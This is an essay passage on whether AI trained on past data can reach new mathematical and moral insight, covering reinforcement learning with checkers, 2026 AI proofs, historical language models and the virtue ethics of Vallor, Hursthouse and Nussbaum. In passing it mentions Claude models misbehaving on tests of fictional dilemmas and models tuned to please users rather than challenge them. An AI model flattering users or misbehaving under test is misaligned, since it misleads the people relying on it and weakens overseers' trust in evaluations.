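A program can check an answer without having been given it in advance. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems that had no known solution when the organisation posted them, but for which a program can check any proposed solution. One asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. Finding such a grid is extremely hard, but a program can check one in a moment by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

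In a simple version of training with such a check, the model makes eight attempts at a problem and the checker passes one. The successful attempt scores 1 and the others score 0, so the average is 0.125. The training program weights each attempt by its score minus the average, which gives +0.875 for the successful attempt and −0.125 for each failed one. The program then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the successful attempt more probable and those in the failed attempts slightly less probable. Over many problems, methods that work become more common in the model's output, whether or not anyone has written them down.

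If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model therefore has to be able to succeed sometimes at the start, and pretraining on human writing gives it that ability. The attempts also have to differ, because eight identical attempts would get the same score and every weight would again be zero. As Vallor points out, the randomness that temperature introduces adds no information, but it produces different attempts, and the checker adds information about which of them work.

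In her metaphor, this is light that doesn't come from the human past. She could object that people invented the checker and the rules of mathematics. But people also invented the rules of chess, and those rules don't contain a record of future games.

### Mathematics in 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, the company had given its model about 4,000 such problems, and each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average. For 42% of the results, OpenAI released a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

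One result concerns the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that these zeros all lie on the centre line of a vertical strip from 0 to 1. Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver of the strip. OpenAI's model proved that there are none to the right of 7/8 and therefore, by symmetry, none to the left of 1/8, which rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. The number theorist Frank Calegari called this an intermediate result that "no one ever imagined would be proved" without proving Riemann's conjecture as well.

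Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the conjecture itself. He had found it with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians used several proof-checking programs to confirm the next day that every step is valid. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's own account, in which he guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

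Another of OpenAI's October results settles a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. This version asks whether any procedure can tell, for every equation of a certain type, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known the answer for whole numbers since 1970. The obvious approach to fractions was to define the whole numbers within them in a particular way, which nobody had managed to do. The model's proof avoids that step, so on this problem at least, the model didn't follow the approach of earlier attempts.

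In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and that nothing like it had happened before in the history of science. Counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by searching until something turns up, make up only 78 of OpenAI's 372 October results, or 21%, by the count of Leech and colleagues.

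The proofs can't have been in the training data, because nobody had them. So the strong reading of Vallor's first premise, that such systems cannot get beyond the patterns in their data, is false in any ordinary sense of "beyond". She could define "extending a pattern" broadly enough to include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the definition would then also include most of what mathematicians have ever done, and being limited to extending patterns would no longer be worth worrying about.

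Mathematicians differ on how new the *ideas* are. Roman Sauer, one of the contributors to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a favourite trick of his own in the solutions to two of OpenAI's problems, which he says could hardly be more different from each other. He still calls the solutions "deeply creative", and mentions the common wisdom that human mathematicians each have only a few tricks, which they keep reusing. Leech and colleagues note that the model's paper on the zeta function presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, although it also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson credits all 372 papers with "clever new ideas". These remarks suggest that many of the discoveries are new combinations that turned out to be true. That doesn't diminish them, but it does mean that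 combination is more powerful than Vallor's phrase "slight statistical variations" implies.

People set the standard of success for these results beforehand, and the results did not change it. OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems. The Lean statement of the 7/8 result is nine lines long and uses a definition of the zeta function that was already in the standard library. Some mathematicians now question the standard itself. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with a remark by the mathematician Bill Thurston that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", and not theorems by themselves. By that measure, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has delivered little so far. When Alpöge tried to produce a version that people could read, it came to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem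 in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Mathematicians are the ones reconsidering what their subject is for, though AI has given them a strong reason to do so.

### Is there a checker for ethics?

Mathematicians nearly always come to agree on whether a proof is correct, but people reach no comparable agreement on how much to tell a colleague about his weak proposal. Vallor once tried to explain to a leader in the race for human-level AI that the problem of justice has no mathematical solution. She told him that people's values and interests conflict and can't all be measured on a single scale, so people have to deliberate, negotiate and appeal to one another. According to Nautilus, he replied that he thought this just meant she was bad at math.

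Her point matters for training because a developer who wants to reward good moral answers needs a score, which usually comes from people who rate the answers or from principles people have written down. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the question of whether a married woman should control her own property, and a panel of Englishmen from 1800 scores them instead of the checker. Seven attempts defend the law of the time, which gave control to the husband, and one argues that a wife should keep what she earns. The panel passes the seven and fails the other. The average score is 0.875, so each conventional answer gets a weight of +0.125 and the dissenting answer gets −0.875. Training therefore makes the unexpected moral insight rarer, although the same arithmetic makes an unexpected proof more common when the checker passes it.

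A proof checker would have accepted the 7/8 result even if every number theorist had expected it to be false, but a panel's judgments depend on its members' opinions. Developers can ask raters to apply the ideals people profess rather than the habits they have, which may produce a better model than the panel of 1800 would. Someone still has to state those ideals and judge whether an answer meets them.

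Some things in ethics can still be checked. Moral views can contradict each other, moral arguments can be invalid, and moral claims often depend on facts. Philosophers commonly follow John Rawls in describing moral reasoning as adjusting principles and particular judgements until they fit together, and this can be done better or worse.

The property example shows how much such checks can achieve. English law in 1800 already allowed widows and unmarried women to own property. Anyone who defended the law on the grounds that women couldn't manage money therefore had to explain why a woman lost that ability when she married and regained it when her husband died. A critic needed no new moral principle to make this objection, and a model could have found it by comparing the law with the reasons people gave for it. A fair-minded member of the panel might have approved the argument while still disliking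 its conclusion, which suggests that scoring the two separately is one way around the panel's prejudices.

Experience later provided another check. Parliament changed the law in 1870 and 1882, and marriage survived. Anyone who had opposed the reform because they thought it would destroy family life had made a false prediction.

Each of these checks has a gap, however. A contradiction can be resolved by giving up either side. Someone who believes she never deceives colleagues, but emails one of them "I enjoyed reading it" about a proposal she found dull, can become consistent by writing more honest emails or by giving up the belief. Logic can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, in ethics as in Lean, but people who disagree about morality often don't share premises the way mathematicians mostly do. Experience is a slow check, and it can reach the model only through somebody's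 report. Wives in 1800 knew a good deal about what the law did to them, but they wrote few of the books that a model of the period would have learned from.

The success in mathematics therefore carries over only partly to ethics. A model can produce new moral arguments, and people or programs can throw out many of the bad ones, so comparing it to a rear-view mirror understates what it can do. But several consistent positions will usually remain. A defender of the old law could have dropped the claim about money and said only that a husband ought to have authority over his wife. That position contains no contradiction that a program could find and makes no false prediction that experience could expose. To reject it, people had to ask what justified a husband's authority instead of treating that authority as a justification.

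## Can a model's moral outlook differ from its training data?

Vallor's best-known evidence that AI repeats the moral past concerns programs that rank people. It supports her first premise well for those programs. The premise is harder to support for language models, because their training data includes people's objections to the morality of their time as well as the morality itself.

### Hiring and hospital care

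Amazon wanted a hiring program that would be less biased than its recruiters, but it trained the program on records of the recruiters' decisions. As Gordon and Vallor discuss, the program marked an applicant down for having been president of a women's chess club. Amazon hadn't given the program the applicants' gender, but the word "women's" and the names of some colleges were associated with bad outcomes in the past. Amazon scrapped the program, and the story became public in 2018.

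Vallor concludes that algorithms lack the intelligence to tell patterns people want to keep from patterns they want to drop, but intelligence might not have helped much here. A hiring record shows who got the job, but not a rejected applicant's complaint that the decision was unfair. A person who knew only those records could easily have come to the same conclusion about chess clubs.

Her other main example is a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic selection. The Black patients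 had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and the white patients 3.8. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers then worked with the program's manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which cut the measured bias by 84%.

The corrected version was also trained on past records. The mistake had been to treat medical spending as a measure of medical need, and the researchers could show this because the records also contained diagnoses and test results. Vallor suggests another remedy, a program that flags applications about to be rejected for a bad reason. These cases show the harm done when developers take past decisions as the standard, as they often do, but they don't show that developers who use past data have to do this.

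However, correcting a model cannot recover what nobody recorded. Vallor describes people who are missing from the data because nobody valued their work. Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, add cultures that pass on their traditions mainly by word of mouth. The gap is probably worse for earlier centuries. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on about 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% came from books in Harvard's library collections, and 0.07% came from the proceedings of the Old Bailey, the London criminal court where servants and labourers gave evidence. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, report a colleague's warning that such models can reproduce colonial hierarchies because they depend on which archives survived and were digitised.

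### Asking a model from 1800 about slavery

Suppose someone asks a language model trained only on texts written up to 1800 whether slavery is wrong. Much of its training data would come from people who accepted slavery, often without defending it, as in newspaper advertisements for runaways or plantation accounts. But by then Quakers had been publishing attacks on slavery for decades, and Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, published his autobiography in 1789.

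Suppose that one in ten passages about slavery condemns it and the other nine accept it (the figures are invented). A model that matches its data will condemn slavery about one time in ten if the question contains no other cues. If the question uses Quaker phrasing that is 20 times as common in the condemning passages as in the others, the odds of a condemnation rise from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of 69%. If a planter instead asks in language that is 20 times as common in the accepting passages, the odds fall to 1:180, and the model condemns slavery about once in 180 tries.

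The model therefore reflects the majority's views but also contains the minority's arguments. A reader who asked for the best case against slavery could get something like Equiano's or the Quakers'. The planter would get his own opinion back, perhaps better expressed. Vallor's mirror metaphor describes the planter's experience very well but the curious reader's rather badly.

Researchers have built models fairly close to this one. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained talkie on English text from before 1931, and *Introducing talkie* describes it as the largest such model they knew of. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, had people guess how talkie would finish sentences on moral questions. Talkie answered that interracial marriages are unsuccessful because racial differences are "hostile to harmony". It also called spanking a misbehaving child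 and the death penalty for murder justifiable. Because the model could take more than one position on the same question, the researchers sampled it repeatedly and gave priority to the position it took most often. The answers they present are therefore roughly the model's majority view, and the discarded samples contain its minority answers.

Participants could also question talkie freely. They often pointed out that its answers supported equality in the abstract but its judgements about particular groups did not. Its answers therefore already included the principle they needed to criticise those judgements. As far as the experiment shows, though, only the participants noticed the conflict.

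The wording of a prompt can bring out prejudice as easily as dissent. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained on text from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", two of them continued it as a newspaper column, and the smaller one produced the stock figure of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. Given "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger one wrote a birth notice. This is only one sample of each kind, but the phrase about Galicia already treats Jews as a problem, and the continuation did too. A classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840 likewise repeats its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank, according to *Lüshi-1840* (2026).

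Evidence from inside modern models also suggests that pretraining stores several moral concerns whose weight can change. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in 14 models. They recorded a model's internal activity as it read scenarios about one concern, and subtracted the average activity for other scenarios. Adding this difference to the model's activity while it answered a moral questionnaire made the model favour that concern more, and subtracting the difference made the model favour it less. The effect was close to proportional to the amount added or subtracted in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern. The researchers found these differences in models before post-training, which strengthened some and weakened others. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model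 has absorbed one fixed outlook from its data, though making a model favour loyalty isn't the same as producing a good argument for it.

### Learning from nine centuries

A model might learn from past changes in values how to move beyond the values of its own time. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, a set of tests for this, because they worried that assistants trained on present-day preferences would reinforce present-day moral mistakes. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they further trained Meta's Llama 3 models on text from that century to stand in for the people of the time. They scored each model's answers to a questionnaire of about 5,100 items as 19 numbers, so that they could measure how similar two sets of values are.

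A separate assistant model then goes through the centuries in order, learning from the preferences of each century's stand-in. One task requires it to match the values of the century it has reached, and another scores it on how closely its values resemble those of later centuries. In the last task, the stand-in also learns from the assistant, and the score depends on whether the stand-in's values end up closer to or further from those that came next in real history.

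Some training methods updated the assistant each century, while others projected the trend in preferences forward. For example, if one century's stand-in preferred answer B to answer A, the preference was scored as −1, and if the next century's preferred A, it was scored as +1. A straight line through those two points gives +3 for the following century, so the assistant trains on three copies of the preference for A.

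Projection didn't clearly help. A method without projection scored best at anticipating later values, with 31.7 out of 45. Under a different training procedure, projection did help, scoring 29.5 against 23.3 without it, though Qiu and colleagues attribute its advantage in such cases partly to stability. On the task with two-way influence, a method with projection came first, 38.96 to 38.65. The researchers call all these results exploratory.

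The models used to stand in for past centuries are a bigger problem than the scores. Llama 3 had already been trained on the modern internet, and another modern model had cleaned the old texts and put them into modern English. When the 13th-century model was asked how God relates to the King, its answer was that in many monarchies "the King is often considered to be appointed by God". No one in the 13th century would have put it like that. Qiu and colleagues concede that the models can reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent.

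The tests also count whatever came later as progress. The researchers chose this to avoid building in their own view of how morality should change. But a 15th-century assistant that foresaw the growth of the Atlantic slave trade, and adopted the values that went with it, would have scored higher. The tests measure foresight, and foreseeing a moral disaster does not by itself make someone a better person.

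Qiu and colleagues describe another limit, which they call foundational. Trends are fairly easy to project, but new moral concepts, which they think have driven much of moral progress, are not. This is close to Vallor's own view. As a remedy, they suggest having AI help with moral philosophy itself, instead of only fitting curves to past opinion.

### Training towards ideals

People who build historical models regard post-training as a source of contamination. Luo and colleagues warn that ordinary examples of instructions and answers would bring modern perspectives into their 1913 model, so they built its answers almost entirely from words in the old documents. Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to judge talkie's replies, and say this inevitably made its behaviour less true to its period. Developers of ordinary assistants want post-training to change a model's perspective in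 this way.

Post-training steers a model towards answers that raters prefer or that fit written principles, and people often prefer better conduct than their own. A rater who has told many polite lies may still choose the more honest of two replies. With written principles, developers can have a model criticise its own answer against a principle and rewrite it, then train the model on the rewrite. They can also have a model judge which of two answers fits the principle better, and reward that answer.

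The longest published example is the constitution that Anthropic released for its Claude models in January 2026. It sets a higher standard of honesty than most people set for themselves. Many people think it's fine to say they love a present they dislike, but Claude is supposed to avoid even white lies like this. The constitution therefore aims for behaviour that is probably in the minority in the training data. However, the rule applies to what Claude sincerely asserts on its own behalf. It might allow "I enjoyed reading it" in an email that Claude drafts for somebody else to sign, because that is not obviously Claude's own assertion.

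Anthropic writes in the constitution that it doesn't want Claude's ethics to be limited by the flaws and mistakes of the people who made it. If Claude comes to understand ethics better than people do, Anthropic hopes it will use legitimate argument to help them understand it better too. But Anthropic also wants Claude to keep a strong default of behaving conventionally, and to treat a conclusion that seriously conflicts with widely shared values as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong.

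Under these rules, a Claude in 1790 could have concluded that slavery was wrong, since many ideals that people already shared pointed that way, and it could have argued against it. It could hardly have helped someone escape. But the constitution also asks Claude to give balanced information on contested political questions and generally not to volunteer its own opinion on the most heated ones. The slave trade was such a question in 1790, when Parliament was taking evidence on it. Anthropic warns against false balance, but the rule has to work without hindsight, and it is difficult to tell false balance from fairness when half of respectable opinion is on the wrong side.

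A model seems to learn more from material about why to act well than from drilling on the right answers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared several ways of improving the behaviour of older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

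Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), by Jack Lindsey, also of Anthropic, was less optimistic. It says that alignment training, the part of post-training meant to give a model good values, "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, which show what a good method did in particular experiments, because Lindsey is describing how such efforts often turn out. But his remark matters for the first premise. If a model has learned honesty mostly in conversations that are recognisably about ethics, it may answer a hurried request for a two-line reply to a colleague with the polite falsehood that most people would have written.

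### Who chooses the ideals

Vallor can fairly reply that post-training may lift a model above average behaviour, but the ideals it aims at also come from the past. A few people at a company select those ideals, and the model then applies the same ones in millions of conversations. Pock and colleagues put the complaint more strongly. They think a pretrained model already contains many moral systems, and that alignment removes most of them, leaving "the idiosyncratic values of the aligners". But they favour written principles over raters' preferences, partly because a constitution can take any form.

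The point about old ideals is the weakest part of the reply. The abolitionists also used inherited ideals, mainly Christian teaching and the idea of natural rights, and applied them to people whom others had left out. If drawing on existing ideals counts as repeating the past, then most admired moral reformers were repeating it too.

Two more serious objections are that only a small number of people choose a model's ideals and that their choice persists. A person who loses an argument about slavery may think differently the next day. A user can get a model to change its position within one conversation, but the next user meets the same model as before. Anthropic can revise its constitution and has done so, so the ideals aren't permanently fixed, but this also means that most of the learning happens among the developers. Whether this could lock a society into one set of values depends on how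 people respond to such models as well as on the models' output.

The first premise is almost entirely true of a program that ranks people by their resemblance to those who succeeded before, unless somebody changes what it predicts. The claim that language models can *only* extend the dominant patterns of the past is false, because a prompt can bring out a view that was rare in the data, and post-training can make it the usual answer. But somebody has to prefer that view first, and nothing in the 1800 model would lead it to favor Equiano's view over the planter's. Even if a model detected, as talkie's questioners did, that its statements about equality conflict with its verdicts, it could resolve the conflict by dropping its support for equality.

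## What would count as a new virtue?

If the virtues people need today are in the historical record, as Equiano's arguments were in 1800, a model could help to find them. But Vallor's second premise implies that moral growth now requires at least some virtues that the past does not supply.

### Self-making and unsustainable habits

Vallor starts from autofabrication, Ortega y Gasset's term for making oneself. Her summary of Ortega's view, quoted in Graeff's *The AI Mirror book review*, is that the most basic human impulse is "to be an engineer". In her lecture, Vallor describes the task as deciding how much of the past to keep and what to create. Keeping things as they are is also a choice. People sometimes drop a commitment they promised to hold for life, or make one they swore they never would. Groups do the same when they invent new politics or press new moral claims. Her book, quoted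 in Stanford Social Innovation Review, calls for "a movement of collective autofabrication".

Autofabrication means that people can depart from their own past, but this doesn't require a new virtue. A liar who resolves to become honest is making himself into something he has never been, though honest people have existed for a long time. Vallor needs another argument to show that people must develop virtues nobody has had before, and she looks for one in the state of the world.

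Vallor says the dominant economic, political and environmental patterns of human life are under growing strain and "jointly unsustainable". In her view, they benefit fewer and fewer people while harming everyone else, and they endanger humanity as a whole. Fernandez says the dangers listed in her book include climate change, the collapse of biodiversity and political instability. If a way of life can't continue, it doesn't help to have a machine reproduce it more efficiently.

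That is hard to dispute, but it concerns what people do rather than what traits they need. A man whose drinking is ruining his health also has an unsustainable way of life. He has to change it, and temperance, one of the oldest virtues, would help him.

### The twelve technomoral virtues

Vallor offers the twelve virtues of *Technology and the Virtues* as a starting point and expects people to revise them:

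- honesty: respect for the truth, and skill in showing that respect
- self-control: choosing, and ideally wanting, what contributes most to a good life now and later
- humility: recognising the limits of our technical knowledge and control
- justice: seeking a fair distribution of technology's benefits and risks
- courage: intelligent fear and hope about what technology may bring
- empathy: openness to being moved by other people's feelings to help them
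- care: skill in meeting other people's needs in person
- civility: deliberating and cooperating with fellow citizens of a networked world
- flexibility: adjusting what one does, believes and feels as conditions change unpredictably
- perspective: seeing particular moral events as parts of a larger whole
- magnanimity: moral ambition and leadership, above petty quarrels
- technomoral wisdom: the practical wisdom that brings the other eleven together

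Nearly all of Vallor's virtues have old names. The newest, "empathy", entered English in the early twentieth century, but Vallor groups it with compassion and sympathy, which are much older. She also says that almost all societies value such traits. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews infers that people need to maintain and renew the virtues they have, not acquire a new set. He adds that an Aristotelian might not count flexibility and perspective as separate virtues, since any virtue involves both.

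He also suggests two useful additions, discretion and resolve, though these too have old names. Discretion matters more when hundreds of people from different parts of someone's life read the same Facebook feed. Resolve is the ability to keep one's moral bearings among people whose outlooks differ widely.

### Old words, new standards and new traits

A virtue's name doesn't show whether the virtue is new, because people can use a familiar word for an unfamiliar standard. Environmental philosophers have thought about this more than most, since many of them believe that people's treatment of nature calls for a new ethic. In *Environmental Virtue Ethics*, the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse distinguishes new virtues from old ones that have been reinterpreted. Her examples suggest dividing the reinterpreted virtues further, into those that are only applied to new situations and those whose content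 changes.

Sometimes an old virtue is applied to a new situation. An engineer who refuses to sign a rigged safety report on a self-driving car shows a kind of honesty that any medieval merchant could understand. Hursthouse thinks much environmental damage comes from familiar vices, such as greed and short-sightedness, "on an unfamiliar stage".

In other cases, the standard for a virtue changes. Hursthouse argues that people who know how much animals suffer to produce cheap meat, and still enjoy eating it, don't deserve to be called compassionate. She compares them to someone who owns no slaves but knowingly enjoys the fruits of slave labour. For most of history, a person who was kind to neighbours could count as compassionate however much meat they ate. Philosophers' idea of gratitude is changing in a similar way. Galvagni (2023), in *Climate Change and Virtue Ethics*, describes Karen Bardsley's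 proposal that people can owe gratitude even where nobody meant to benefit them, and therefore to the natural environments that keep them alive. *Yesterday's Virtue Ethicists Meet Tomorrow's High Tech* (2018) makes the same kind of claim about the virtues on Vallor's list, giving eight ways technology must transform them.

A trait that earlier people could not have recognised is much harder to find. Hursthouse calls introducing a new virtue "a formidable task". It would normally need a new term or concept for a coherent way of acting, feeling, noticing and reasoning that human beings are capable of. Adults would also have to be able to start teaching it to children.

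Hursthouse's own candidate is "being rightly oriented to nature". Parents already teach the beginnings of it when they tell a child not to slash at a spider's web, or explain that a creature that looked stupid is really doing something brilliant. But she says it matters little whether this virtue is new, because anyone who had fully rethought the old virtues would have acquired it. If so, what seems to be a new virtue may be a thorough change in several old ones.

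In a footnote to *When Utilitarians Should Be Virtue Theorists*, Jamieson (2007) suggests that cooperativeness may be "a candidate for creation", because ancient and modern writers on the virtues appear to have neglected it. Yet people have cooperated, and thought better of those who did it well, for as long as they have farmed. This slightly weakens the claim that training on past data holds back moral growth, since a language model learns from letters, novels and court records as well as treatises, and may pick up virtues that philosophers neglected.

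A society can also change which virtues it puts first. Graeff describes Vallor's complaint that Silicon Valley prizes perseverance and efficiency, even though some projects ought to stop. Vallor would give more weight to humility, care, courage and civility. This change involves only old virtues, but it still departs from the dominant pattern.

### Nussbaum's test

Martha Nussbaum's *Non-Relative Virtues* (1987) offers a way to tell a new virtue from a new opinion about an old one. It argues against the view that lists of virtues merely express local custom. Aristotle, she points out, usually starts from a sphere of experience rather than from a word his neighbours admired. A sphere is a part of life in which nearly everyone has to make choices, such as facing danger, managing bodily appetites or dividing limited resources. He says that several of the virtues he describes have no name.

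The thin definition of a virtue is whatever reliably disposes someone to act well in its sphere. The thick definition spells out what acting well there consists in, and people disagree about that. Nussbaum compares the word "thunder", whose thin definition is that noise in the clouds, whatever it is. Someone who attributes the noise to Zeus and someone who attributes it to electricity have rival theories of the same thing. Similarly, Aristotle's great-souled man thinks himself worthy of great things, while the Christian ideal is to think oneself small. Nussbaum treats these as rival answers to one question, how to regard one's own worth, rather than as different virtues. *Friendship as a Non-Relative Virtue* likewise treats Aristotle's account of friendship and a contemporary one as rival answers to one question.

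One can test whether a virtue is new by identifying its sphere and asking whether earlier people had to act in it. If they did, only the thick definition can be new.

Honesty is a good test case because Vallor admits that people have "never been less certain what honesty as a virtue looks like". Its sphere is what we lead other people to believe. Everyone who has ever talked has had to act in that sphere, and even the problem of the ready-made email has precedents. Ministers have long signed letters their secretaries wrote, and in 1741 the novelist Samuel Richardson published a book of model letters for readers to adapt.

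Conventions about signing letters that someone else wrote have differed with the occasion. Hardly anyone thinks a minister deceives the public by signing a secretary's reply about drainage. But a suitor who copies a love letter from a manual passes off someone else's eloquence, and perhaps feelings, as his own. On Aristotle's narrow account of truthfulness, he is untruthful because he claims more for himself than is true. An AI-drafted note of sympathy to a colleague falls between these cases. The sender may think a signature means "I approve this", while the recipient takes it to mean "I thought about you and found these words".

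When people agree on what someone vouches for with such a signature, they will have a new thick definition of an old virtue. Honesty therefore meets the test for an old virtue whose content is changing, but not for a new virtue. The sender can take the question and many partial answers from the past, but can't learn from it what this colleague will assume.

Whether a virtue counts as new depends on how broadly we describe its sphere. "What we lead others to believe" covers everything from cave paintings to deepfakes, so nothing in it can be new. If we narrow the sphere to what we lead others to believe by means of a language model, everything in it is new, because the sphere itself is only a few years old. Nussbaum gives no rule for choosing between these descriptions. A reasonable rule is to keep the broad one as long as the same considerations decide the old and new cases, as they mostly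 do for the email.

Nussbaum also concedes that no experience is free of culture. Following Michel Foucault, she notes that the ancient Greeks classed sexual desire with hunger and thirst as an appetite to master, and didn't sort people by the sex of the partners they preferred. It would be naive to treat modern arguments about homosexuality as a continuation of Greek ones. But she argues that cultures still overlap enough for argument, and that modern audiences can be moved by *Antigone* even though they don't share its ideas of death and womanhood.

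The most radical objection to Nussbaum comes from Karl Marx, who thought a better society would abolish some spheres altogether. Generosity with one's possessions, for example, makes sense only where people have possessions. Nussbaum doubts that much of ethics would disappear, but she accepts that a sphere like this one can. If spheres can disappear, presumably new ones can also appear, and a new sphere would give Vallor a genuinely new virtue.

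The best example may be one that Hursthouse mentions in passing. Aristotle believed that no species could be destroyed, so for him nobody had to decide whether to let one die out, as people do today. A sceptic can redescribe concern about extinction as care for what we pass on to our descendants, which is ancient. But the similar redescription of honesty left out little, whereas this one leaves out most of what troubles people about extinction, including any concern for the species itself.

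### Where new moral understanding comes from

People may need a new answer about how to act well even in an old sphere of life, and philosophers disagree about how people arrive at one. Their accounts have different implications for whether AI systems trained on past data hold back moral growth.

Michele Moody-Adams, in *The Idea of Moral Progress* (1999), argues that people make moral progress by gaining a deeper understanding of concepts they already have, such as justice, and by living accordingly. She doubts that reformers need radically new moral ideas. In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), she discusses "affected ignorance", in which people choose not to know what they could and should know. A slaveholder who praised justice but avoided asking how the people he enslaved lived already had the concept he needed.

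If she is right, a good mirror might help a great deal. The record contains the ideal and much of the evidence that people fall short of it, so a model can compare the two and prompt people to explain the gap. Aristotle, as Nussbaum reads him, criticised his own society in this way. He called old Greek customs such as buying wives barbaric, and said that people seek "not the way of their ancestors, but the good". Affected ignorance limits this help, because people who don't want to know won't ask, and a model tuned to please its users is unlikely to keep challenging them.

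Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) examines a case in which the concept was missing. Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University after a senior scientist repeatedly groped her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, the form asked why she had left. She had no accepted name for what had happened, so she gave her reasons as personal, and the office refused her claim. In 1975 she met a group of women who discovered that they had all had similar experiences. They considered several names, including "sexual intimidation" and "sexual coercion", before someone suggested "sexual harassment". Fricker uses "hermeneutical injustice" for the wrong that people suffer when their society's shared ideas don't allow them to make sense of their own experience.

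In this case, the missing concept wasn't in the data. A model trained on benefit claims up to 1974 would have learned that women leave jobs for personal reasons, and more such claims would only have made it more confident. Vallor can fairly cite this case as an example of what a mirror can't show.

Still, "sexual" and "harassment" were both ordinary English words, and a model asked to name the women's experiences could easily have listed the names they considered. Somebody would first have had to describe those experiences to it. Vallor herself compares a prompt to new light falling on the mirror, so by her comparison a model isn't confined to its training data. But the women also learned from being in a room together that the problem wasn't personal. If each had confided in a chatbot instead, each might have received good advice without ever finding out about the others.

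Moody-Adams could reply that the women deepened an old idea, fairness at work, and this seems right as well. They needed a new concept to see that the old one applied. The new concept named a wrong rather than a virtue, but it made the virtue of justice easier to practise. Hursthouse says that an honest person is good at noticing occasions of dishonesty. A just employer similarly needs to be good at noticing injustice, and before 1975 even a well-meaning employer could have looked at Wood's case and seen only a man who flirted too much.

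In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre ties the virtues to shared practices, such as medicine or farming, and to traditions, which he sees as long-running arguments about what is good. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), he argues that when members of a tradition face a problem they cannot solve by its standards, they need new concepts that solve the problem, explain why the old ones failed, and remain continuous with what the tradition stood for.

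A language model is trained on text from many moral traditions but doesn't belong to any of them. MacIntyre opens *After Virtue* by imagining people who recite surviving scraps of science after a catastrophe has destroyed the practices that made them meaningful, and he thinks modern moral talk resembles this. An AI-written answer that joins a Confucian phrase about duty to a liberal phrase about rights might be a good example. On his view, the model's mixing of sources is a bigger problem than their age. A Confucian scholar could still use a model to find out how earlier Confucians dealt with a similar crisis, but she and her colleagues would have to judge whether Confucians could accept the solution.

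MacIntyre's view is also awkward for Vallor, who wants a virtue ethic that people everywhere can share. The Notre Dame reviewer raises a related doubt, arguing that a standard of virtue needs a community whose members trust one another and admire the same people. Christians, Muslims, liberal democrats and Marxists have tried for centuries to unite the world around shared principles, and none has succeeded. He thinks a shared vocabulary for discussing virtue is a more realistic aim.

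### Does anyone urgently need new virtues?

Story leaves this premise open, but others have given reasons to doubt it. Hursthouse observes that nobody calls for a new ethic to deal with war or poverty, because we suppose those problems would largely disappear if more people were just, honest and unselfish in the usual ways. She thinks it reasonable to suppose the same about environmental problems. John Passmore, an early writer on the subject, said that dealing with them required "that old-fashioned procedure, thoughtful action".

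Urgency can even count against relying on virtue. Galvagni describes what Sophie-Grace Chappell calls the timescale objection, that character takes a generation or more to change and climate change must be dealt with sooner. Joachim Wündisch therefore prefers "green votes" to green virtues. A selfish man may vote for strict limits on emissions because he fears a miserable old age, and his vote counts as much as anyone's. Jeremy Bendik-Keymer adds that in a society with badly adapted institutions, even a fully virtuous person will keep contributing to the damage. Jason Kawall has replied that only virtuous people will push institutions to improve, but the selfish voter seems to be a counterexample.

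Vallor could best answer by first giving up the claim that people need traits nobody in the past could have recognised. Her second premise doesn't depend on it. Moral growth still requires going beyond the dominant patterns if people have to work out what honesty now demands, or put care and humility ahead of perseverance. People can use old materials in that work, as they did in abolition.

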